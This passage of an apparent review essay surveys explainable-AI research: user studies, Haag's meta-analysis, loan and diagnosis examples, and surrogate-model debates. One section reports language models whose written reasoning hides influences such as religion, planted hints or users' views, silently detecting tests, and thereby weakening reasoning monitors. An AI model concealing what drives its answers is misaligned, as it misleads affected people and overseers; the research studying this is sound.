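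The hypothesis held up for one group of compounds. According to *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance*, the substructures led to a new structural class of antibiotics that acts against MRSA and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, two kinds of bacteria that resist common drugs. The antibiotics also worked in infected mice.

The results in bacteria and mice are good evidence about the compounds but weaker evidence about the explanations. *Advances in deep learning for antimicrobial research* says the study proved that models for drug discovery can be interpretable, but the compounds could have worked even if the search procedure had misidentified what the networks were responding to. The explanations may not have been necessary either, since researchers had already found the antibiotic halicin using an earlier network whose prediction came without an explanation. They did give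 chemists a shared structure to investigate, whereas predictions alone would have given them only individual compounds. To measure how much this helps, researchers would have to compare the success rates of compounds chosen with and without explanations.

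## Do people understand or decide better when given explanations?

Researchers have compared people with and without explanations on more ordinary tasks, such as judging reviews, pricing apartments and reading X-rays. Such comparisons are rare. Ashley Suh and colleagues found in 2025 that fewer than 1 per cent of papers on explainable AI test their claims about explainability on people. These comparisons matter most to anyone who accepts a pragmatic account like Páez's, on which an explanation succeeds only if it helps its recipients understand the model.

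Some studies test whether people can predict what a model will do, some whether they decide better with its help, and some how much they trust it. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that the results are often inconsistent, mainly because researchers evaluate explanations in different ways. Afroogh and colleagues distinguish trust, which they define as psychological confidence in a system, from reliance, which is practical dependence on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that people may follow a system's wrong advice because they trust it too much, but also by mistake or to avoid responsibility for the decision.

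### Predicting what the model will do

In most user studies, a model counts as simulatable if people can predict its outputs. (Lipton used the word more strictly, for models whose whole calculation a person can work through.) *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether five kinds of explanation help people predict a model's outputs. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

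In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted the output for an edited version of the input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so participants could not succeed just by working out the right answer.

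The explanations were LIME, a rule that nearly always guarantees the output for similar inputs, a series of edits that reverses the output, a similar known case (a prototype), and a combination of all four. The prototypes came from a model designed to classify inputs by their similarity to stored cases, so they were not post-hoc explanations. Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did":

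| Explanation | Change in accuracy, reviews (points) | Change in accuracy, income (points) | Rating, reviews | Rating, income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Rule | +1.7 | +5.0 | 3.9 | 5.0 |
| Series of edits | −1.9 | +5.3 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Without explanations, participants predicted about 63 per cent of the outputs for reviews and 71 per cent for incomes. Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant, and its margin of error was about 9 points either way. When Hase and Bansal grouped the same data by type of test, prototypes also produced a significant gain of 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. Two of the twenty comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one. The study was too small to rule out moderate benefits from the other methods.

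An explanation can help a reader predict a model's output. The model classified the review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment". The edited review kept both words, so a reader could correctly infer that the output would stay positive. For another review, LIME gave tiny weights to all five words it listed. Three of those words changed in the edited version and the output flipped, which a reader could not have predicted from the weights.

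*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) found a clearer benefit for a very simple model. In the first of four experiments, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices in New York, most of them with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. Those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting their model's estimates, while those who saw all eight weights of the larger model were worst.

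Some researchers now use language models instead of human participants, which is much cheaper. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation they are meant to test. They may also benefit far more from explanations than people do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked two language models and 28 people to predict a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 31 percentage points for the weaker language model and 15 for the stronger one, but by only 2 for the people.

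### Deciding with the model's help

People who can predict a model's output may still not know when it is wrong. The broadest evidence on decisions comes from Haag (2026), whose meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* covers 33 studies in which people classified cases. It measures effects in standard deviations, so if participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 would be a gain of 5 points.

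| Comparison | Effect | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations, against AI alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

Most of the benefit therefore comes from the AI's advice. Explanations add about one percentage point in the example above, and may add nothing, because the better studies found the smallest effects. Feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance. Haag found moderate variation between studies, most of it from five unusual results.

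Simple arithmetic helps to explain why the benefit is so small. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the AI is right with probability p. If people follow a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, their accuracy is

p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b).

An explanation that merely persuades people makes them follow the AI more often both when it is right and when it is wrong. If both rates rise by 10 percentage points and the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, people's accuracy rises by 8 points, although they have not become better at spotting errors. If the AI is right half the time, their accuracy does not change.

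Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) made a similar criticism of earlier research in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*. They list eight studies in which explanations seemed to help, and in every one the AI would have done better alone. In one, people identified fake hotel reviews with 51 per cent accuracy by themselves and 75 per cent with the AI and its explanations, but the AI alone was 87 per cent accurate.

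Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer and book reviews or answered questions from the law school admission test. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations added no significant benefit over showing the AI's confidence in its answer. The explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

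Explanations written by language models seem to have the same problem. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on the AI, but their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Average accuracy did not improve, and persuasive explanations made people take longer to decide.

Even a complete and accurate view of a model can make its errors harder to notice. In an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a model greatly overestimated the prices of two apartments that had more bathrooms than bedrooms. Participants who saw the model's weights corrected these estimates less than those who did not, probably because the weights distracted them from the odd layout. In a later experiment, the difference almost disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartments were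 unusual.

Doctors face a harder version of this task. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure, sometimes with advice from a model. They made some of the models systematically biased. One, for example, wrongly favoured pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-rays, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant areas. Without any model, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time:

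| Model | Change without heat maps (points) | Change with heat maps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps may have prevented a little of the harm, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. In this experiment, unlike many real cases, the maps contained a warning. Most of the harm remained because clinicians did not notice the warning or act on it.

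### When explanations make checking easier

Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make the AI's answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI's advice. In easy mazes, explanations did not reduce over-reliance. In hard ones, people accepted fewer wrong answers if they also saw the AI's proposed route, because checking a route for walls is much quicker than solving the maze.

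Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2024 that an explanation helps people decide well only if it helps them verify the AI's answer, and that most explanations do not. In the credit example, a loan officer who reads that high utilization counted against an applicant can quickly check that entry against the credit card statements and may find an error in the file. But no document shows whether the applicant will repay, so an explanation of the score cannot make the prediction itself easy to check.

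How people receive the advice also matters. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, some participants saw highlights only on words that supported the AI's answer, while others also saw highlights on words that supported the opposite answer. The second group was less likely to follow the AI's wrong answers, probably because the extra highlighting drew attention to contrary evidence. In one of the apartment experiments, people made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who saw its weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments.

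Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting a model's advice, for instance by requiring them to decide first. These designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

### Trust and the illusion of understanding

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 that people think they understand everyday devices such as zips until they have to explain how the devices work. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Michael Chromik and colleagues (2021) found something similar with explanations of a model's outputs. People without technical training rated their understanding of the model lower after being tested on what they had learned.

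Explanations can raise people's confidence much more than their accuracy. In Hong and Roth's study, participants' average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 with explanations, while their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent. Some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the same questions twice. Some participants also abandoned correct predictions because of a plausible detail in the explanation that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

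*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. They were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8 per cent after seeing the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose significantly when they saw the explanation. They had been told that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so most of them would have done better to follow it more often.

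An unfaithful explanation can also make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani (2020) built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender. They produced explanations that reproduced nearly all of its outputs but mentioned only other features correlated with race and gender. Law students were much more willing to trust the model when shown these explanations than when shown one that mentioned race and gender.

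An explanation can mislead people even when nobody intends to deceive them. In *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, Cedro and Martens (2026) recommend turning feature scores into stories, which they expect people to understand more easily. In their example, SHAP gives a loan applicant's requested amount a score of 0.13 towards bad credit risk and the applicant's age a score of 0.12 in the other direction. In the story, the model "starts by looking at the requested credit amount" and age then pulls the assessment back. But SHAP scores contain no information about the order in which a model does anything. The story adds steps that nobody has observed, and they are part of what makes it easier to follow than the list of scores.

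Cedro and Martens also found that text with no explanatory content could match or beat real explanations on standard automatic measures of language quality. The user studies they review mostly measure whether people find explanations convincing, satisfying or easy to understand, and a plausible explanation could score well on all three even if it were false of the model.

Expert approval has the same weakness. *Explainable AI needs formalization* observes that a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis more if told that the model had based it on tissue the radiologist also considered cancerous. But such agreement shows only that the explanation is plausible. Experts may also reject a good model because a faithful explanation highlights a suppressor variable that seems irrelevant to them.

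Ratings also did not predict usefulness in Hase and Bansal's study. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. A small relationship is therefore possible, but LIME had the highest average rating for both models and clearly helped with only one.

### What the results say about the methods

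A good or poor result in a user study doesn't show whether an explanation is faithful. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people the model's own weights, which were faithful because they were the model itself, yet seeing them made its mistakes harder to notice. In the pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, the highlighted words also came directly from the weights of a simple model. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system illustrates that an explanation can get a good result even when its highlights are random.

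To find out whether faithfulness helps people, researchers would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same. For instance, they could give some loan officers the credit formula's true reasons and others false reasons in the same format. Philipp Spitzer and colleagues (2025) came close to this and found that incorrect explanations harmed people's reasoning and their performance with the AI, according to a summary by Prolific, a company that recruits research participants. Haag could not examine the question across studies because too few reported how valid their explanations were or varied that validity enough.

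These experiments also provide little evidence about the people a decision affects. Their participants mostly had to judge whether the AI was right, whereas a rejected applicant wants to find a mistake in their file or learn what to change. Counterfactual explanations had no measurable benefit in Haag's analysis, but they could still help that applicant.

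## Do a language model's stated reasons, or accounts of its internals, explain better?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If a lender used a language model to assess applications, the model could generate reasons for a rejected applicant in plain English, without feature scores or a surrogate model. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain an output by describing the parts of the network that produced it.

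### Reasons for either decision

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of loan applications that differed in one detail. In one pair, a single sentence about the applicant's religion reversed the decision of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Neither response cited religion. Both discussed the same debt-to-income ratio, but one treated it as a decisive objection and the other treated it as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

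Each response might reasonably justify its decision, but the ratio cannot explain why the decisions differed, because it was the same in both applications. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, yet it cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. Some of those decisions may have flipped by chance, so a response that doesn't mention religion has not always left out a cause. But chance should reverse decisions about equally often in each direction, so it is unlikely to explain the overall difference.

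When a model explains an answer it has already given, it continues a text that now contains the application and the decision. Training favours continuations that resemble good human writing, and most close decisions can be given a reasonable justification. Training can therefore favour a reasonable explanation even if it doesn't match the calculation behind the decision. A rejected applicant who read about the debt ratio couldn't tell that a sentence about religion would have changed the result.

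### Planting a hint

Readers usually can't tell which influences a model's stated reasons leave out, so researchers add a known one. They ask a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and select the cases where the hint changes the answer. Then they check whether the stated reasoning mentions the hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) traces this design to Miles Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could change models' answers without being mentioned in their reasoning.

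Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these models with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When further training led models to exploit hints more often, they acknowledged doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

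Young used the same six kinds of hint on 12 models with publicly available weights. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, so the low rates of 2025 do not hold for every reasoning model. Three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, which makes small differences between models hard to interpret, but the range across models is much larger than that.

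An applicant would normally see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. Only the reasoning referred to the hint in 55.4 per cent of them, and only the final answer did in 0.5 per cent. The figures come from a keyword search, so they show that the reasoning referred to the hint, not that it admitted following it.

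Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, set a stricter standard by looking for a statement in the reasoning that the model was tailoring its answer to the user's preferences. They tested 15 models, including 2026 releases such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. Information about the user's views appeared in the user's message or in material returned by a tool, such as a set of emails. It was either a plain summary or raw material from which the model had to infer the views.

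When its answer followed the user's views, every model was less likely to state that it was tailoring the answer if the information about the user came from a tool rather than a message. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Every model was also less likely to state this if it had to infer the views. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap between tools and messages. Gema and colleagues used one language model to judge the responses and a second to check the judgments. The second gave higher rates for every model but confirmed the main findings.

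A lender's model might well receive bank statements and emails as raw documents through tools, so the less favourable results may be the relevant ones. Even reasoning that mentions a planted hint may leave out influences that nobody planted.

### When the reasoning is part of the computation

A language model can need the reasoning it writes before its answer, just as a person multiplying two long numbers on paper needs the intermediate figures, because it uses the earlier steps as input when it produces the later ones. If the model could not have reached the answer without writing the steps, they cannot be a rationalization of an answer it had already computed. Scott Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025. They pointed out that the earlier failures came from tasks that did not require written reasoning, and argued that monitoring the reasoning becomes reliable when a task does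 require it.

Written reasoning has an advantage over post-hoc explanations, which play no part in producing the output, because it can influence the model's answer. Researchers can test this by cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. Tamera Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models and found that the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks.

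But reasoning can help to cause an answer and still leave out something else that influenced it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this on thyroid diagnoses. They counted written reasoning as necessary if the model, Qwen3-8B, had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without it. They then removed one line from the patient's file, such as the patient's sex, and measured how much less often the model got the diagnosis right. If p₁ is the success rate with the line and p₀ the rate without it, then

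R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the correct answers that the line must have influenced. For example, if removing the line lowers the success rate from 50 to 40 per cent, R is 0.2. This assumes that the line's presence does not make the model more likely to succeed by some route that doesn't use it.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct answers, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 per cent. The reasoning almost never included either as a factor, although each was necessary for the diagnosis.

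Most of these entries' influence on the answer depended on the written reasoning. To check whether an entry also affected the answer separately, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning written without it, added it to the file at the point where the answer had settled, and made the model answer at once. The effect was only about 7 per cent of its usual size for the patient's sex and 14 per cent for the other entry. The entry changed what the model wrote, which changed the diagnosis, but the model did not identify the entry as a reason in its text.

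A reader of that reasoning could learn which written steps led to the diagnosis, but not that the diagnosis might have been different for a patient of the other sex. Bürger and colleagues tested only models with up to 31 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They expect reasoning to reveal an influence more reliably when the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it.

Models can also do useful computation without writing any of it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models filler tokens, which contain no reasoning. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8 to 57.0 per cent on one task and from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent on another. The extra computation must therefore have happened in the network's internal activity.

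Models seem to be getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The argument from necessity applies to fewer tasks as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

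### Describing the mechanism

Mechanistic interpretability looks for the missing steps inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it by four requirements. An explanation must:

- concern the neural network itself, as distinct from the software around it;
- refer to things that are really in the network, not just to convenient fictions;
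- trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output;
- be falsifiable, so that a test could show it to be wrong.

The requirement about causes is the causal-mechanical standard of Salmon and the new mechanists, which a list of feature scores does not meet. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's intermediate steps to match the model's internal activity layer by layer.

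Suppose someone claims that each of the two small networks that compute the credit model's paired points adds 4 points for a short history, then cancels them if utilization is not high. The claim matches the output of both networks, but it describes the steps of only the one that calculates 4 × ReLU(H) − 4 × ReLU(H − U).

An intervention can test the claim. An applicant with a short history and no high utilization gets 0 points from either network. Only the network that the claim describes has a unit that computes ReLU(H − U). Switching off that unit should remove the cancellation and raise the applicant's result to 4 points, and it does.

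Ayonrinde and Jaburi also use interventions to decide what internal activity represents. On their account, if activity represents a property, such as high utilization, a probe must be able to read that property from it. Removing that information must also make the model perform worse, and inserting it into a run on another input must make the model more likely to respond as if that input had the property.

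### How far the descriptions reach

Researchers often study large language models through the internal features of a sparse autoencoder, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did with GPT-2 Small. In 2024, Bushnaq pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing the activity at one layer with the best autoencoders' reconstruction of it usually made the language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a chain of causes through several layers requires several replacements, which may make its predictions still worse.

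An autoencoder of this kind is a surrogate for part of the network. An account of how its features interact may be correct about the surrogate but wrong about the original network, and it omits whatever the reconstruction leaves out. Researchers can reduce the risk of error by intervening on the original network, but they still have to explain what the autoencoder did not capture.

Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that autoencoders may be unnecessary. Researchers turned to them because many individual neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Using better tools, and counting each neuron's positive and negative responses separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the neuron responses in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. A 2023 project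 that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable in an earlier model.

If this is right, researchers can study the network itself instead of a surrogate. But Cammarata presents it as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Researchers could also know what each neuron responds to without knowing how thousands of them combined to produce a loan decision. In the terms of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the network might be decomposable without being simulatable.

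There may also be more than one good description of the same network. Depending on its settings, a sparse autoencoder may find one broad feature or split it into several narrower ones, and researchers have no agreed rule for choosing between them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that one of these decompositions must be the true one. Biologists can describe a neuron as firing, or describe the ion channels that make it fire, and both descriptions identify mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network has a unique internal explanation, but accept that the best account of it for a particular person depends on that person's concepts and purposes.

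The biological comparison works only when the descriptions are compatible, as those of the firing and the ion channels are. If two descriptions imply different effects from switching off a unit, they cannot both be right, and further interventions can settle which effect occurs. If two incompatible descriptions predict the same results for every intervention researchers have tried, the evidence does not yet favour either.

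A full description of the network might still not explain the loan decision, because a lender's system may also include a program that retrieves documents, a second model that checks the first, and rules for combining their outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that we may learn little about how such a system behaves from an explanation of one network.

### Translating internal activity into words

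Some newer methods translate parts of a network's activity into text instead of seeking a complete mechanism. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the language model they want to explain. One learns to turn a set of internal activity values into a written description, and the other learns to recover the values from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery, so the description has to contain information about the activity.

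The researchers used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. The descriptions indicated that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output, and other methods supported this finding. Someone reading only the model's stated reasons would miss this kind of influence.

However, the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or readable. A false detail can survive if it does not interfere with recovering the values, and the two copies could come to use some phrases in ways that people would misread. Like the model's stated reasons, the descriptions are hard to trust because they are plausible text written by a language model. Researchers still need interventions to find out whether the model used the information described.

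Another method, the Jacobian lens, averages gradients over many positions in a text to get a linear map from a layer's activity to words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards noisy gradients and filters out spurious words. This version recovers the intermediate results of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but a single linear map for each layer still only approximates what the rest of the network does.

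According to Lindsey's December 2026 update, the Anthropic team has found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Translating internal activity into text is proving feasible, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It now concentrates on safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's interpretability team a year earlier.

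Someone who already suspects that religion matters to the loan decision can delete the sentence and run the model again, as with the hospital tag on X-rays. Knowing what to suspect is harder. Arcuschin and colleagues had another language model read a small sample of applications and propose details that might influence the decision. A description of internal activity could suggest an influence that is hard to notice in the applications, and researchers could then test it by changing the application.

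## Is an approximate explanation still an explanation?

Sparse autoencoders, LIME surrogates and short decision trees only approximate the networks they are used to explain. Some critics conclude that such approximations do not explain the network at all.

### The rationalization objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave the best-known version of this criticism. The field usually understands an explanation as a separate model meant to reproduce most of what a black box does. Rudin argues that such explanations "must be wrong" on some inputs, because an explanation that matched the black box on every input could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and people who can't tell when it is wrong can't rely on it.

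Even near-perfect agreement would not satisfy Rudin. Zerilli would tolerate an explanation that cites race for a risk model that does not use race, provided the explanation predicted the model's scores well, but Rudin denies that this is an explanation. She thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may depend on race only through race's correlation with the other factors. Rudin would rename such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

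Fleisher calls this line of criticism the rationalization objection, and sets out what he considers its best version:

1. A post-hoc explanation consists of a model that computes a different function from the original.
2. That model sometimes disagrees with the original.
3. An explanation with both of these features probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.
4. Therefore, post-hoc explanations do not provide a significant degree of understanding.

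The argument does not apply to every post-hoc method. A counterfactual explanation isn't a replica of the model, so it can be completely true without making the model unnecessary. For example, it is true that the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had not had high utilization, even though this leaves out a great deal.

Surrogates are more vulnerable. Suppose the lender runs LIME on the denied applicant's file, gives all 16 possible files equal weight, and allows only two components in the explanation. LIME then keeps delinquency (D) and inquiries (I), drops short history (H) and high utilization (U), and produces

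g = 1 + 3D + 2.5I.

This gives the applicant a score of 6.5. The real score is 9.5, but both are above the threshold of 6, so the surrogate correctly predicts the denial. It also implies that removing either the delinquency or the inquiries would get the loan approved, which is false. A surrogate's correct prediction for the applicant therefore does not show that its explanation is correct.

### Useful falsehoods in science

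Fleisher accepts that surrogates compute something different from the models they are used to explain, and that they are sometimes wrong. He argues that they can still provide understanding, because many good scientific models have the same two features. The ideal gas law relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature by treating its molecules as if they took up negligible space and did not attract each other. No real gas is like this. The law is only roughly accurate, and only under some conditions, and the van der Waals equation is more accurate. Yet students understand gases better after learning the ideal gas law.

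His other example departs much further from the truth. Vampire bats that have fed will regurgitate blood for bats that have not. To explain how this could evolve, biologists use a game in which two players meet repeatedly and do best by returning favours. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove the real effects of chance and sexual reproduction so that people can see the effect of reciprocity.

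Deliberate falsehoods of this kind are called idealizations. Fleisher distinguishes them from plain mistakes by looking for three benefits. An idealization makes a model simple enough to understand. It can mark a factor as unimportant by giving it an obviously false value, such as zero attraction between molecules. It can also suppress real influences so people can focus on the one that interests them. He finds all three benefits in LIME, which produces a short weighted sum, sets the coefficients of minor components to zero, and ignores inputs far from the one it explains.

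The comparison is weakest on whether users know what has been left out. A physicist knows that molecules attract each other and at what pressures it is safe to ignore this. People who see a LIME coefficient of zero can't tell whether the component makes no difference or LIME dropped it to keep the list short. In the example above, high utilization gets a zero even though removing it would reverse the decision.

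According to Fleisher, a surrogate needs more than these benefits, since an obviously false model can be simple too. It also needs the kind of support that scientific models need, such as successful predictions. He concedes that explanation methods often disagree with each other and that well-supported uses of them may be rare at present. He concludes only that there is no objection in principle to surrogates providing understanding. The gas law is enough to establish this, because it is a counterexample to the general claim that an inaccurate model with a different structure can't provide understanding. It doesn't show that any particular surrogate does.

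### Which distortions are harmless?

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, proposes a way to answer it. She contrasts the gas law with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms spread much further. It therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution, and RIVM later removed the limit. Both models contain falsehoods, but the gas law distorts only what makes no practical difference to the behaviour it explains. Physicists can confirm this by adding terms for the interactions between molecules. At low pressure and high temperature, the extra terms hardly change the result.

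Sullivan asks what an explanation is for, what kind of idealization it uses, what standards that kind must meet, and whether the people who receive it understand its limits. She then evaluates LIME and SHAP as if they were meant to work like the gas law, keeping the features that make a difference and distorting only the rest. She considers three possible rules:

- Mapping: the explanation gives the same output as the model for every input.
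- Elimination: removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, alone or together, leaves the model's decision unchanged.
- Probability: one of the other rules holds with a probability above some chosen threshold.

LIME and SHAP fail the mapping rule. Sullivan cites tests from 2019 in which the best method came close to 85 per cent agreement with the model and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested the elimination rule. But in 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues had hidden a model's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, which suggests that these methods don't reliably satisfy the elimination rule either.

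Anyone who can run the model can apply the elimination rule to a single case. The two-component surrogate fails because it treats high utilization as irrelevant, yet removing high utilization turns the denial into an approval. If LIME gives weight only to the applicant's file and the four files with one mark removed, its explanation consists of short history and high utilization instead. Removing the delinquency or the inquiries alone leaves the denial in place, but removing both lowers the score to 4 and reverses the denial, so this explanation fails too. A list of short history, high utilization and delinquency passes, because the score without the inquiries is 7, which is still a denial.

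A full list of Shapley values also passes, but only because it treats none of the four marks as irrelevant. It splits the pair's 4 points evenly, which is fine for dividing up the whole score but harmful to an applicant deciding whether to pay down a debt.

How well a counterfactual explanation works also depends on its purpose. A method can ignore how a person's finances are connected and still describe the model correctly, but its advice on recourse may be bad. Sullivan notes that most recourse methods do not aim at a causal model of the applicant's situation, so she counts them as failures for that purpose. Advice restricted to things the applicant can change can also conceal the main reason for a decision, such as the applicant's race. Sullivan thinks such advice is legitimate as long as the people who get it know that it is advice and may not explain the decision.

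Sullivan suggests using several methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond. Disagreements between the methods can be informative. For example, occlusion gives high utilization 4 points and Shapley values give it 2. An engineer who knows both methods could infer that high utilization interacts with another mark, though most applicants could not. Sullivan points out that nobody has a rule for weighing conflicting explanations and that seeing several may confuse people, so she thinks this approach may suit only engineers who are auditing a model.

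### Replacing the black box

Rudin proposes avoiding the problem by using inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She suggests a rule that would bar black boxes from certain decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are.

Her main example is a list of rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everybody else. An algorithm called CORELS found this list by minimizing

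share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, another rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list's true and false positive rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. People have to enter the data, so more factors also create more chances for mistakes. If each of 130 entries has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a typing error, 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one.

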